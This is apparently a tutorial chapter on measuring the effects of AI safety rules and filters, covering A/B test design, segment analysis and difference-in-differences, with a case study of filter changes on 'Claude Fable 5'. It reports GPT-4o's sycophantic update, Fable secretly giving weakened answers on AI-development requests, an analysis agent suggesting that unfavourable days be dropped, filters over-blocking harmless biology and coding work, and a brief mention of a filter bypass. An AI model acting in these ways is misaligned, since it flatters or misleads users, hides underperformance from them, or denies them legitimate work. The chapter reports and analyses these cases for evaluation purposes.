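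Effects that linger after a switch can bias a switchback. Suppose agents succeed 80% of the time under the old rule and 70% under the new one, and the rules alternate every four hours. For the first hour after each switch, agents perform as they did under the previous rule because its backlog is still there. The average success rate is then 72.5% in new-rule periods and 77.5% in old-rule periods, so the measured loss is 5 points instead of 10. Discarding the first hour of every period removes the bias but loses a quarter of the data. Longer periods reduce that share, but leave fewer periods to compare.

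### Naming the segments and setting limits on harm

Before the test starts, the developer should write down the segments to examine, the outcomes, the duration and the limits on harm. The segments should include the groups with the largest forecast losses. Spotify's *What is Segment Analysis?* recommends choosing segments before seeing the results, because checking 20 segments at the usual 5% significance level should produce about one false alarm.

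AI tools make it easier to break this discipline. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff analyse experiments. In some sessions it recommended dubious techniques, such as removing days with unfavourable results. One user asked it for any seven-day period with a significant result. Meta now audits finished sessions for such searches. A developer who wants to ship a safety rule is instead tempted to look for a week when the harm was not significant.

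Limits on the harm a change may cause need their own statistical tests. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes how Spotify separates success metrics, which should improve, from guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set margin. For a safety rule, the success metric might be the violation rate, and a guardrail might be the share of legitimate tasks completed. As in an equivalence test, the guardrail data must rule out a loss larger than the margin, but unlike in an equivalence test, a gain of any size is acceptable. Spotify also tests both kinds of metric for clear evidence that they got worse.

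A limit on the average can miss severe harm to a minority. In *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) simulated a trial with 2,000 participants and one check halfway through. The treatment harmed 10% of participants by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the rest. A common stopping test, applied to all participants together, ended the trial less than 20% of the time.

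The harmed group was large enough for a separate analysis to detect the harm. At the halfway check, it would have about 50 people in each arm, so a harm of one standard deviation would be about five times its standard error, well above the test's threshold of 2.37. A developer who had named that group in advance would almost certainly have stopped the test.

Adam and colleagues developed CLASH to help stop an experiment early when it harms a group that nobody has identified. CLASH estimates each participant's probability of harm from recorded features, then gives more weight to people who are more likely to be harmed when deciding whether to stop. They applied it to data from a technology company's experiment with a software update on 500,000 people. The update clearly worsened the experience in one of eight regions, worsened it slightly in three, had no clear effect in two and improved it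 in two. With checks every 20,000 people, CLASH would have stopped the experiment after 40,000 people and the ordinary method after 60,000. CLASH works less well with very small samples or hundreds of features.

Crossing a limit need not end the whole test. In the automated recommender-system experiments described in *AgentX* (2026), a strategy that crosses a guardrail goes to a person for review instead of being discarded. Adam and colleagues suggest stopping the test for everyone if the harm is serious, and perhaps only for the harmed group if it is mild. They note that stopping a treatment to protect one group may deprive another of its benefits. A developer can suspend a software rule in the affected segment at once and then decide about the rest. The final analysis must then account for that segment's early exit from the test.

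### Checking the sizes of the arms

Before looking at any effects, the developer should check that each arm contains the expected number of users. In the Taobao test, the new arm should have had 20% of the 1,976,770 visitors, or about 395,354. It had 395,276, which is 78 too few. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 560 (√(1,976,770 × 0.2 × 0.8)), so the test passes this check.

According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, about 6% of the company's tests failed this check. At LinkedIn, the share used to be about 10% among tests that analysed only users who met some condition. Microsoft hides a test's results if chance would produce so large a mismatch less than once in 2,000 tests.

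Missing users matter because they are often the ones most affected by the change. When the web portal MSN increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16, engagement appeared to fall because some users had engaged so much that a bot-detection program removed them from the data. Once the team fixed this, the result reversed. A test of a safety rule could miss harm in a similar way. If blocked users leave before the software saves a log, the new arm's data will not include the people worst affected.

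A mismatch can also come from an earlier fault. Microsoft used device IDs to assign users of one product to arms, and in 2020 a bug gave some of them duplicate IDs. A few days after these users received new IDs, a test on the product raised an alert about the sizes of its arms. To find the cause, analysts usually start by repeating the check in each segment, because the fault is often in only one.

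### How large platforms look for segment effects

Large platforms expect users to respond differently to the same change. Spotify says such differences are common across its 186 markets. *A framework for causal segmentation analysis with machine learning* (Hejazi, Zheng and Anand, 2021) says most product changes at Netflix are likely to affect segments differently. It describes sherlock, a Netflix tool that estimates the effect in each segment and tests which segments benefit. In the paper's synthetic example, a new interface changes viewing by between −2.8 and +5.1 hours, depending on the segment. The segment figures give an average gain of about 0.9 hours, but 41% of accounts are in segments where viewing falls.

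Other companies have built similar tools. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (Xie, Chen and Shi, 2018) describes one that Snap has used on many tests to measure effects by country, device and other features. Meta's GAS system divides users into bins by features such as activity level and estimates the effect in each bin. *Decoding ML Decision* (Yun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on GAS and evaluated on 20 experiments with half a billion users each. This system also flags features that change quickly, because a rule tailored to this month's heavy users may soon apply to different people.

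A long list of segment effects is hard to act on. *Concise Summarization of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Using Total Variation Regularized Regression* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that merges segments with similar effects and reports as few differences as possible. In a live Microsoft test of gender-based recommendations, the method showed a more negative effect for female customers, with a further difference for TV series. Deng, Zhang and colleagues argue that companies should use such findings mainly to improve one version for everyone, because maintaining several versions of the code is expensive.

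LinkedIn's single cap on notifications for all members is the closest of these cases to a safety rule. *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity* (2019) reports a live test of that cap against caps chosen for different groups of members. The tailored caps significantly increased the number of sessions while keeping the measures LinkedIn wanted to protect within acceptable bounds. A uniform limit can therefore perform worse than tailored limits even when it seems to work well on average.

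### Getting more precision from the same traffic

Few agent developers have half a billion users, but they can make their estimates more precise with data collected before the test. A method called CUPED uses these data to predict each user's outcome and subtracts the predictable part. If the earlier data explain a share R² of the variance in outcomes, the variance of the estimated effect falls to 1 − R² times its original size, equivalent to having 1/(1 − R²) times as much traffic. The estimate stays centred on the true effect in large samples because the earlier data cannot depend on which arm the user was later assigned to.

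How much earlier data helps depends heavily on the outcome being measured. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, Deng, Xu and colleagues cut the variance by about half on Microsoft's search engine Bing, which is equivalent to doubling the number of users. But Microsoft's *Deep Dive Into Variance Reduction* reports that in one part of a product, the gain for more than 68% of metrics was equivalent to at most 5% more traffic, while in another part, the gain for more than 55% of metrics was equivalent to over 20% more traffic. Rare wrongful blocks are probably hard to predict from earlier data, unless the same users keep encountering them.

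The method can also make results noisier within segments. Cosgrove, in *Case studies from a methodologist on an experimentation platform*, found that this happened to about 2% of segment results for some Microsoft products. Better precision doesn't always change many decisions. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) re-analysed 1,296 experiments on Spotify's platform under one decision rule, and 23.1% of changes qualified for launch with variance reduction, compared with 21.5% without it.

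A larger gain is possible if the rule applies in only a few sessions and the developer can identify them in both arms. Suppose a filter flags 1% of sessions and lowers their task completion rate from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls by 0.2 points, and detecting that fall with 80% probability takes about 630,000 sessions per arm. If the developer compares only the flagged sessions, the test needs 79 of them per arm, which takes about 7,900 sessions per arm to collect.

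To make this comparison, the developer must also run the new filter silently in the old arm and log the sessions it would have flagged. The developer should select sessions by their first flag, because the rule changes what happens after that. A new line in a system prompt usually triggers no comparable event to log.

Past experiments are another source of precision. If similar rule changes had effects with mean μ and variance τ², and the new test gives an estimate y with variance v, the pooled estimate is:

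(1 − B)μ + By, where B = τ²/(τ² + v)

Suppose earlier rule changes lowered task completion by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the new test shows a loss of 5 points with a standard error of 2. Then B = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the pooled estimate is a loss of 1.8 points.

In *Learning Across Experiments and Time*, Li (2025) tested pooling on simulated data modelled on 78 experiments at the fashion retailer ASOS. Pooling all the experiments reduced the mean squared error by only 1.2%, but pooling each one with similar experiments reduced it by 27.2%. This second method improved the estimate in 82.4% of experiments. Pooling would make an unusually harmful rule look ordinary, so the limits that stop a test should use the unpooled estimate.

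### How many sessions a rare harm requires

Suppose the old rule wrongly blocks legitimate work in 0.1% of sessions, and the developer wants to know whether the new rule doubles that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₀ to p₁ at the 5% significance level, each arm needs about:

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ = 0.001 and p₁ = 0.002, n is about 23,500. The developer would expect about 24 blocked sessions in the old arm and 47 in the new one. The table shows the case where the harm affects only a segment with 1% of the traffic.

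| Change in the rate of blocked work | Sessions per arm | Sessions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% in all traffic | 23,500 | 47,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% in the segment, analysed separately | 2.35 million | 4.7 million |
| 0.1% to 0.2% in the segment, seen only in the overall rate | 158 million | 315 million |
| 0.1% to 1% in the segment, analysed separately | 106,000 | 211,000 |

A service with 100,000 sessions a day could detect a doubling of the block rate across all traffic in half a day. Detecting a doubling limited to the segment would take 47 days if the segment is analyzed separately, and more than eight years if it isn't, because the overall rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.101%. Detecting the tenfold increase in the last row would take about two days, although the formula is rough when only about one block is expected in the old arm.

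These figures assume independent sessions. If each user has ten sessions and outcomes within each user correlate at 0.1, all the figures rise by a factor of 1.9. A developer who tests on only a tenth of general traffic can save time by including all the traffic from the small segment. A paired experiment with extra tasks from the segment is often better.

### Widening the rollout in stages

Developers commonly launch a change in stages, for example to 1%, 10%, 50% and then all of the traffic. The early stages limit the damage from a severe fault, but they have too few sessions to detect a rare one. In a first stage of 1,000 sessions, if the block rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number of blocks rises only from one to two. Each stage should therefore last until it has enough sessions to test the limits set for it, including those for the named segments.

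When Spotify's teams already intend to launch a change, they use a rollout and check only the guardrails. A new safety rule that has passed a paired experiment could be rolled out the same way, if the guardrails measure whether it blocks legitimate work. The developer should compare the arms within each stage before combining the results. Otherwise, the new arm will have a larger share of its sessions from the later stages, and any change in traffic over those weeks will look like an effect of the rule.

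### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A well-run test can miss harm it does not measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update involved several changes to the model's training, not an edit to a safety rule.

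OpenAI's evaluations before launch generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the positive results and the testers' impressions, and it decided to launch the update.

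The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because people may like flattery and rate it highly. Training may have made this worse because it included a new reward based on the same kind of user ratings. OpenAI also said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have caused the problem. So a developer who tests several rule edits separately should also test them together.

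OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and said that it would block future launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could give feedback before a launch. Volunteers may notice problems that ratings miss, but they are not a random sample and may not include the people most at risk. One case also doesn't show how reliable testers' impressions are, because OpenAI did not report how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. If testers have doubts about a safety rule, it is reasonable to read a sample of sessions from both arms, including those with good ratings, before widening the rollout. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users, which is a reason to include different kinds of users in that sample.

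### Withholding a safety rule from the control group

Some people object that a developer who believes in a safety rule should not withhold it from anyone. If the rule prevents leaks of personal data, users in the control arm may suffer leaks that the developer could have prevented. These users probably don't know they are in a test, and neither do the third parties whose data may leak.

The usual reply is that nobody knows before the test whether the rule does more good than harm. The control arm keeps the protection everyone already had, while the new arm risks wrongful blocks. This reply is convincing for a reworded prompt with uncertain effects, but weak for a rule that closes a security hole attackers are already using. In that case the developer should apply the rule to everyone and study its effects by other means.

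For the cases in between, developers can limit how many people go without the new rule, and for how long. A test should end as soon as it has enough data for the decision. Developers can also assign more sessions to the new rule than to the old one. In the example of a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%, an equal split leaves 23,500 sessions under the old rule. Giving 95% of sessions the new rule reduces that to about 8,700, but the test then needs 173,000 sessions in total instead of 47,000. More people also face the new rule before anyone has measured its harm, so this design suits rules with a likely benefit and little expected harm.

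A staged rollout in random order is easier to defend than a permanent control group, because everyone eventually gets the rule. Those still waiting serve as the comparison for those who already have it. This comparison ends when the last group gets the rule, so the developer cannot use it to measure slow effects, such as customers leaving after several months.

The developer can also use a shadow run, in which the new filter checks live requests and logs its decisions without acting on them. Nobody loses any work, and reviewers can estimate the rate of false positives in each segment from a sample of the requests the filter would have blocked. However, nobody has the new protection during the run. If that is the main concern, the developer can enforce the new filter for everyone and have the old one only log its decisions, which identifies the requests that only the new filter blocks.

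A shadow run cannot show whether people or agents would respond to a block by rephrasing the request, finding another route or giving up. After the first step that the new filter would have blocked, the rest of the session would not have happened the same way under enforcement, so later decisions in the log are less informative. Shadow runs are harder for prompt edits, because a second copy of the agent has to run under the new prompt without touching the user's files or sending anything. The second agent can propose its next action at each step, but the developer needs a safe copy of the environment or a live test to see how the whole task would end.

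## Reading the effects when everyone gets the rule at once

An A/B test needs some users to stay under the old rule, but many safety rule changes apply to everyone at once. The developer then has to compare results from before and after the change, or compare groups that the rule affects a lot with groups that it hardly affects. Both comparisons can be badly wrong. Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026 with strict filters on biology and cybersecurity, is a useful case because Anthropic changed the filters several times, and both Anthropic and outside testers published results.

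### Comparing before and after

The simplest estimate subtracts the average outcome before the change from the average outcome after it. That difference has two parts:

Mean after − mean before = effect of the rule + drift

Drift is how much the outcome would have changed without the new rule. A model upgrade, a new school term or a burst of publicity can all cause it. The before-and-after comparison is right only if drift is zero, and we can't check this from the data because nobody was under the old rule after the change.

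The reason for adding a rule can also distort a before-and-after comparison. Developers tend to tighten rules after a bad week, and ordinary weeks usually follow bad ones. Suppose agents normally commit 20 violations a week and by chance commit 35. The developer adds a rule, and the count returns to 20. The rule appears to have cut violations by 43%, even if it did nothing. A longer record helps because the developer can project the earlier trend past the date of the change and check whether the new counts differ from it.

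Fable 5 has no such record. The public has never had the model without its filters, so there is no earlier period to compare with the launch. The cybersecurity filter changed three weeks later, but nearly everything else changed too, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on the model because it had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the filter and used Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for all users. It returned on July 1 with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

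The only baseline for estimating how many more is those first few days in June. The July users were probably also a different group. Subscribers on most paid plans could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable, and after July 7 they had to buy credits.

### Difference-in-differences

A better method estimates the drift from a group the rule does not affect. Suppose a developer turns on a chemistry filter for everyone and upgrades the model on the same day. The success rates in this example are invented.

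| Task type | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (exposed) | 80% | 60% | −20 pp |
| Accounting (unexposed) | 80% | 84% | +4 pp |

The accounting tasks suggest that the upgrade was worth 4 points. Chemistry should therefore have risen to 84%, so the filter cost it 24 points, not 20. This is difference-in-differences:

Effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

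The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the rule they would have changed by the same amount, which statisticians call parallel trends. It also assumes that the rule doesn't affect the unexposed group. If the filter wrongly blocked some accounting tasks and lowered their success by 3 points, the upgrade actually raised success by 7 points, and the estimate understates the loss in chemistry by 3 points. The estimate applies only to the exposed group, so it can't be used to predict how the filter would affect accountants who took up chemistry.

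Parallel trends can hold on one scale and fail on another. Suppose an upgrade raises the success rate on accounting tasks from 90% to 95%, while chemistry, which gets the same upgrade and a new filter, goes from 50% to 60%. If the upgrade adds the same number of percentage points to both, chemistry would have reached 55% without the filter, so the filter appears to have helped by 5 points. But the upgrade multiplied the odds of success in accounting by 2.1. The same multiple would have taken chemistry from 50% to 68%, so on this scale the filter lowered the success rate by 8 points. We can't tell from these four numbers which scale is right. The two scales disagree less when the groups start from similar rates, which is a good reason to look for an unexposed group with a similar baseline.

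A developer can check the assumption by running the same calculation on earlier dates when no rule changed. If the gap between chemistry and accounting regularly changes by 3 points from one month to the next, an estimate of 3 points is weak evidence that the rule had an effect, even with a million sessions. That many sessions make each of the four averages precise, but the comparison still relies on two groups and one date.

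The developer also has to sort users into exposed and unexposed by what they did before the rule, because a filter changes what people ask for. But people who asked unusually many chemistry questions in May will tend to ask fewer in June even without the rule, so it is safer to sort users by their behaviour in April and then compare May with June.

### When the users change

An overall rate weights each group by its share of the sessions, so it changes when the mix of users changes, even though the filter in this invented example stays the same.

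| Group | Fallback rate, both months | Share of sessions, first month | Share of sessions, second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 80% | 10% | 4% |
| Everyone else | 2% | 90% | 96% |

The overall fallback rate drops from 9.8% to 5.1% because more than half of the biologists' sessions have gone, and the filter quite possibly caused that loss. On a dashboard, the drop would look as if somebody had fixed the filter.

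Applying the first month's shares to the second month's rates removes this error and gives 9.8% both times. But this works only for groups the developer has recorded. If virologists leave and ecologists stay, the rate among biologists will also fall. Difference-in-differences doesn't help either, because the filter gives accountants no reason to leave.

Following the same users from month to month keeps newcomers out of the comparison, but users who quit have no second month to compare. Some who stay will stop asking about biology, so they will no longer have fallbacks even though they are still losing out. A developer should therefore track the number of biology requests as well as the number of fallbacks. After a filter is loosened, the fallback count can instead understate the improvement. If each biology request becomes 85% less likely to fall back but people send twice as many, fallbacks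 drop by only 70%.

Changes in price and access cause similar shifts. At launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable in its subscription plans for two weeks and then charge for credits. Casual users would presumably drop out first, which would change the fallback rate even if the filter stayed the same.

### The launch filters

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to vetted organisations. The two differ in their filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes separate AI systems, called classifiers, that look for requests about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, and the user got a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions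 on average.

Outside testers found much higher rates. *The Batch*, a newsletter, collected them in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

| Who measured | What they counted | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long agent tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

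A rate that is low across all sessions can be close to 100% for a specialist, so these figures are consistent. For example, *Claude Fable 5*, a blog post by the security firm CovertSwarm, says "that 5% is the job" in the firm's own trade.

The effect of a flag also depended on how people reached the model. Through the API, the interface that programmers use, a flagged request got a refusal unless the developer had switched on the fallback, which let Opus 4.8 retry it. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of using the fallback, Fable's overall Vals Index score fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Fable must have refused at least 37.6% of those questions, because the drop includes only refused questions that Opus got right on the retry.

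Those two scores show how much the fallback helps a user whose requests the filter has flagged. They can't be used to measure how much the filter itself lowers performance, because that requires Fable's scores without the filter, and outsiders could not test Mythos 5.

Agents' Last Exam provides slightly better evidence. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those that the filters diverted to Opus. The diverted tasks were apparently no harder for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, which passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable handled alone and 24.0% of all the tasks. This comparison is difference-in-differences again, with kinds of task in place of dates. If the same tasks are hard for both models, it suggests that the change of model, rather than harder tasks, caused much of Fable's lower score on the diverted ones.

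A small unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put the same 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with 15 questions from each of eight subjects. Opus answered all of them. Fable's filter blocked 43:

- all 15 in high-school biology, including one on natural selection in giraffes
- 11 in virology
- 9 in college chemistry
- 8 in college medicine
- none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics

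The overall rate of 36% depends on which subjects were chosen. The write-up emphasizes that high-school biology did worse than virology, but with 15 questions each, a four-question gap could be chance. The computer security result is more interesting, because Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly all security questions. Perhaps the filter was triggered by practical work but not by textbook knowledge, in which case the same rule would affect a security student and a penetration tester very differently.

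Fallback counts initially missed one filter. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable at first gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. After a backlash, Anthropic replaced this with an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. These requests would first appear in a fallback log on the day of that change, and an analyst could easily mistake the added transparency for a stricter filter.

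### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Anthropic set the filters to catch requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls this a safety margin: a request has to look clearly safe to pass. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

One reason was the models' capability. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than sophisticated models built for work on proteins. Gene therapy requires that skill, but someone designing a dangerous virus might need it too. Anthropic also argued that intentions are hard to infer from a request. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A capable attacker can describe dangerous work as research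 of this kind.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a filter. Many work for only one narrow kind of request, and with a wide margin that request is often harmless. Anthropic put the Amazon finding in this class, noting that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

The last reason was that building a more precise filter would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months. The company instead chose to block nearly all biology and release the model for everything else. That seems defensible when a catastrophe is possible, but it mostly burdened people who work in biology and medicine.

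### The August update

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic released a new biology filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. According to a footnote to the announcement, fallbacks on all topics combined fell by about 67% on Claude.ai (the chat app), 55% on Cowork (an agent for office work), 17% on Claude Code and 7% on the Claude Platform, which serves developers.

It is tempting to conclude that the update worked far better for people who chat than for people who program. But biology may just have been a small part of what the filters caught in programming. If fallbacks on other topics did not change:

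Fall in all fallbacks = biology's earlier share × fall in biology fallbacks

The equation has two unknowns on the right and one published number on the left, so solving it requires an assumption. The third column below assumes that biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every product, and the fourth assumes that biology had the same share on every product.

| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Biology's earlier share, if biology fallbacks fell 85% everywhere | Fall in biology fallbacks, if biology's share was 79% everywhere |
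|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 70% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 22% |
| Claude Platform | 7% | 8% | 9% |

So differences in exposure alone could explain the whole spread, with the new filter working equally well everywhere. This is the more likely explanation, because programmers probably ask few biology questions, and the last column fits an overall fall of 85% only if nearly all biology fallbacks happened on Claude.ai. But exposure and the filter's effectiveness may both have varied, since developers on the Platform may have asked more research questions, which the new filter still blocks.

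Small shares are also more sensitive to unrelated changes. If fallbacks on other topics fell by 5% for some unrelated reason, biology's share on Claude.ai would be 78%, almost the same as before, but on the Platform it would be 2.5% instead of 8%. This isn't a concern if Anthropic ran the old and new filters on the same recorded requests, because nothing else could have changed.

These figures are relative reductions, not rates, so they don't show which product's users encountered the most fallbacks. The figures would fit a drop from 3% to 1% of sessions on Claude.ai and from 10% to 9.3% on the Platform, but they would also fit if the Platform's rate had started at 1%.

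They also leave out profession. Anthropic expected the largest gains for everyday health questions, biology lessons and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, and the company said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Suppose such research accounted for a tenth of the biology fallbacks and that tenth did not change, while the other nine tenths dropped by 94%. The overall drop would be 85%, but a toxicologist would notice no difference. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% more narrowly, as a drop in how often the filter fires on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

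Complaints reveal some of this, but not reliably. *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users had seen harmless requests trip the filters and sessions stop halfway through a task. It also quoted one person joking after the update that Fable still would not explain how babies are made. Such reports show that the problem existed but not how common it was, and biologists who had already moved to another model had no reason to complain about this one.

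Counting fallbacks also gives each one the same weight, however much it affected the user. At launch, flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8. By August they went to Opus 5, a stronger model, so the fallbacks that still occurred probably hurt users less than earlier ones had.

### Harmful requests that the new filter lets through

The most important missing number is how many dangerous biology requests Fable now answers. A developer can cut false positives by shrinking the safety margin or by building a filter that separates harmless from harmful requests more accurately. Both methods can reduce fallbacks by the same amount but have very different effects on safety.

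Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score and compares it with a threshold. The scores average 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the last row, a better filter gives harmful requests an average score of 4.

| Filter | Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|
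| Original | 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Same filter, smaller margin | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Better filter | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Both changes cut false positives by 86%, but the first lets through seven times as many harmful requests as before, while the second lets through no more.

Anthropic's description sounds more like the better filter. Its staff rewrote the rules that define what the filter should catch, consulted experts, made new training data and retrained the system. They also verified that it would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. But the company published no rate for either filter, so outsiders cannot rule out some loss of protection. Such a loss would be hard to detect in live traffic, since real attempts are rare and disguised. A paired test of both filters on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, would give better evidence.

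### Later versions of the filters

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, came with a new cybersecurity filter. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous filter on Fable 5. That filter was presumably the stricter one from July, so the drop since Fable 5's launch may be smaller than 60%. For example, if the July change had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would bring them to 60, 40% below the launch level.

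Part of the fall came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 was not, while requests for penetration testing and exploit writing still go to an Opus model. Security workers who only needed to find bugs gained a lot from this, but those who write exploits to test a client's defences may have gained little.

The meaning of "false positive" also changed. In August, Anthropic used the term for harmless requests that fall inside the safety margin. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the filter "is not intended to block", which may exclude those requests because the margin is deliberate. Under that definition, the margin can widen while false positives fall, and Anthropic reported both changes since Fable 5's launch. It also said the filter was still more likely to trigger than the one on Opus 5.

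Comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 can't isolate the new filter's effect, because the model changed as well. Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 comes much closer, because they are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 agent tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its earlier, less precise cybersecurity filter was triggered. The benchmark covers work such as physics simulation, formal proofs and speeding up graphics chips, and paddo argues that Fable lost the points on work the filter was never meant to affect.

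That is good evidence of harm outside the filter's target, but the size is uncertain. The gap is between three and four tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.8 if the scores are independent. A difference of 5.1 points then falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Because both versions did the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison might be more precise. The test used the earlier filter, so people using the released version may see a smaller drop.

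Fable 5.2 followed on November 9 at a price per token one fifth lower. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model keeps strong filters in both areas, and the company has expanded the programmes through which biomedical and security organisations can apply for Mythos. If those organisations switch to Mythos, fallbacks on Fable will drop even if the filters don't change.

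## Estimating effects for many groups at once

The published figures on Fable's filters cover four products but no professions. A developer who has the underlying runs can estimate an effect for every agent, task type or customer segment. The simplest method, which is enough for a few large groups, is a table with one row per group showing the success rate under each rule, the difference between the two rates, and the standard error of that difference.

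The table is unreliable when there are many small groups. Suppose a developer tests 20 agents on 30 types of task, with 20 tasks in each of the 600 cells, and runs each task once under each rule. If agents succeed 80% of the time under both rules, each cell's effect has a standard error of about 13 percentage points (√(0.32/20)). Even if the rule has no effect anywhere, the worst cell will appear to lose about 40 points, and dozens of cells will look statistically significant. Merging cells reduces the noise but can hide a badly harmed group inside a larger one.

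### Partial pooling

Partial pooling keeps the small groups but pulls each estimate toward the overall average, more strongly the noisier it is. The formula is the one for combining an A/B test with past experiments, with groups in place of experiments:

Pooled estimate = μ + B(y − μ), where B = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

Here y is the group's measured effect, SE is its standard error, μ is the overall mean, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups.

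Suppose a group's measured effect is −12 points with a standard error of 6, the overall mean is −2, and the standard deviation of true effects across groups, τ, is 4. Then the weight on the group's own result is B = 16/(16 + 36) = 0.31, and the pooled estimate is −2 + 0.31 × (−10), or about −5.1 points. If more runs cut the standard error to 2, B rises to 0.8 and the pooled estimate becomes −10 points.

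The developer can estimate τ from the same table. The measured effects vary partly because the true effects differ and partly because of noise, so τ² is roughly the variance of the measured effects minus the average squared standard error. If the measured effects have a variance of 52 and each has a standard error of 6, τ² is about 52 − 36 = 16, so τ is about 4.

With several agents and task types, a hierarchical model does all this in one step:

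Log-odds of success = b + R(β + uₐ + vₜ + wₐₜ)

R is 1 under the new rule and 0 under the old one, and b is the baseline for this agent and task. β is the average effect, uₐ is how far agent a's effect departs from that average, and vₜ is how far task type t's effect departs from it. The interaction wₐₜ is the part of the effect specific to agent a on task type t. The software estimates separate standard deviations for the u's, the v's and the w's, and shrinks each set accordingly. To report the effect in percentage points, the developer uses the fitted model to predict the success rate under each rule and subtracts the old rate from the new one.

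The estimate for a cell with little data can then draw on the rest of its row and column. Suppose, in percentage points for simplicity, that the average effect is −2, agent A loses 3 points more than average, and chemistry tasks lose 8 more. The model predicts −13 for agent A on chemistry, even if that cell is empty. If the cell has a noisy result, the model moves the estimate toward −13 instead of −2.

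Leaving out the u and w terms forces the estimated effect to be the same for every agent. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) left them out to estimate the average effect of a system prompt on the answers of two models. It estimates that the prompt lengthened answers by 83.8 tokens on average, but this kind of formula cannot show whether one model added far more than the other.

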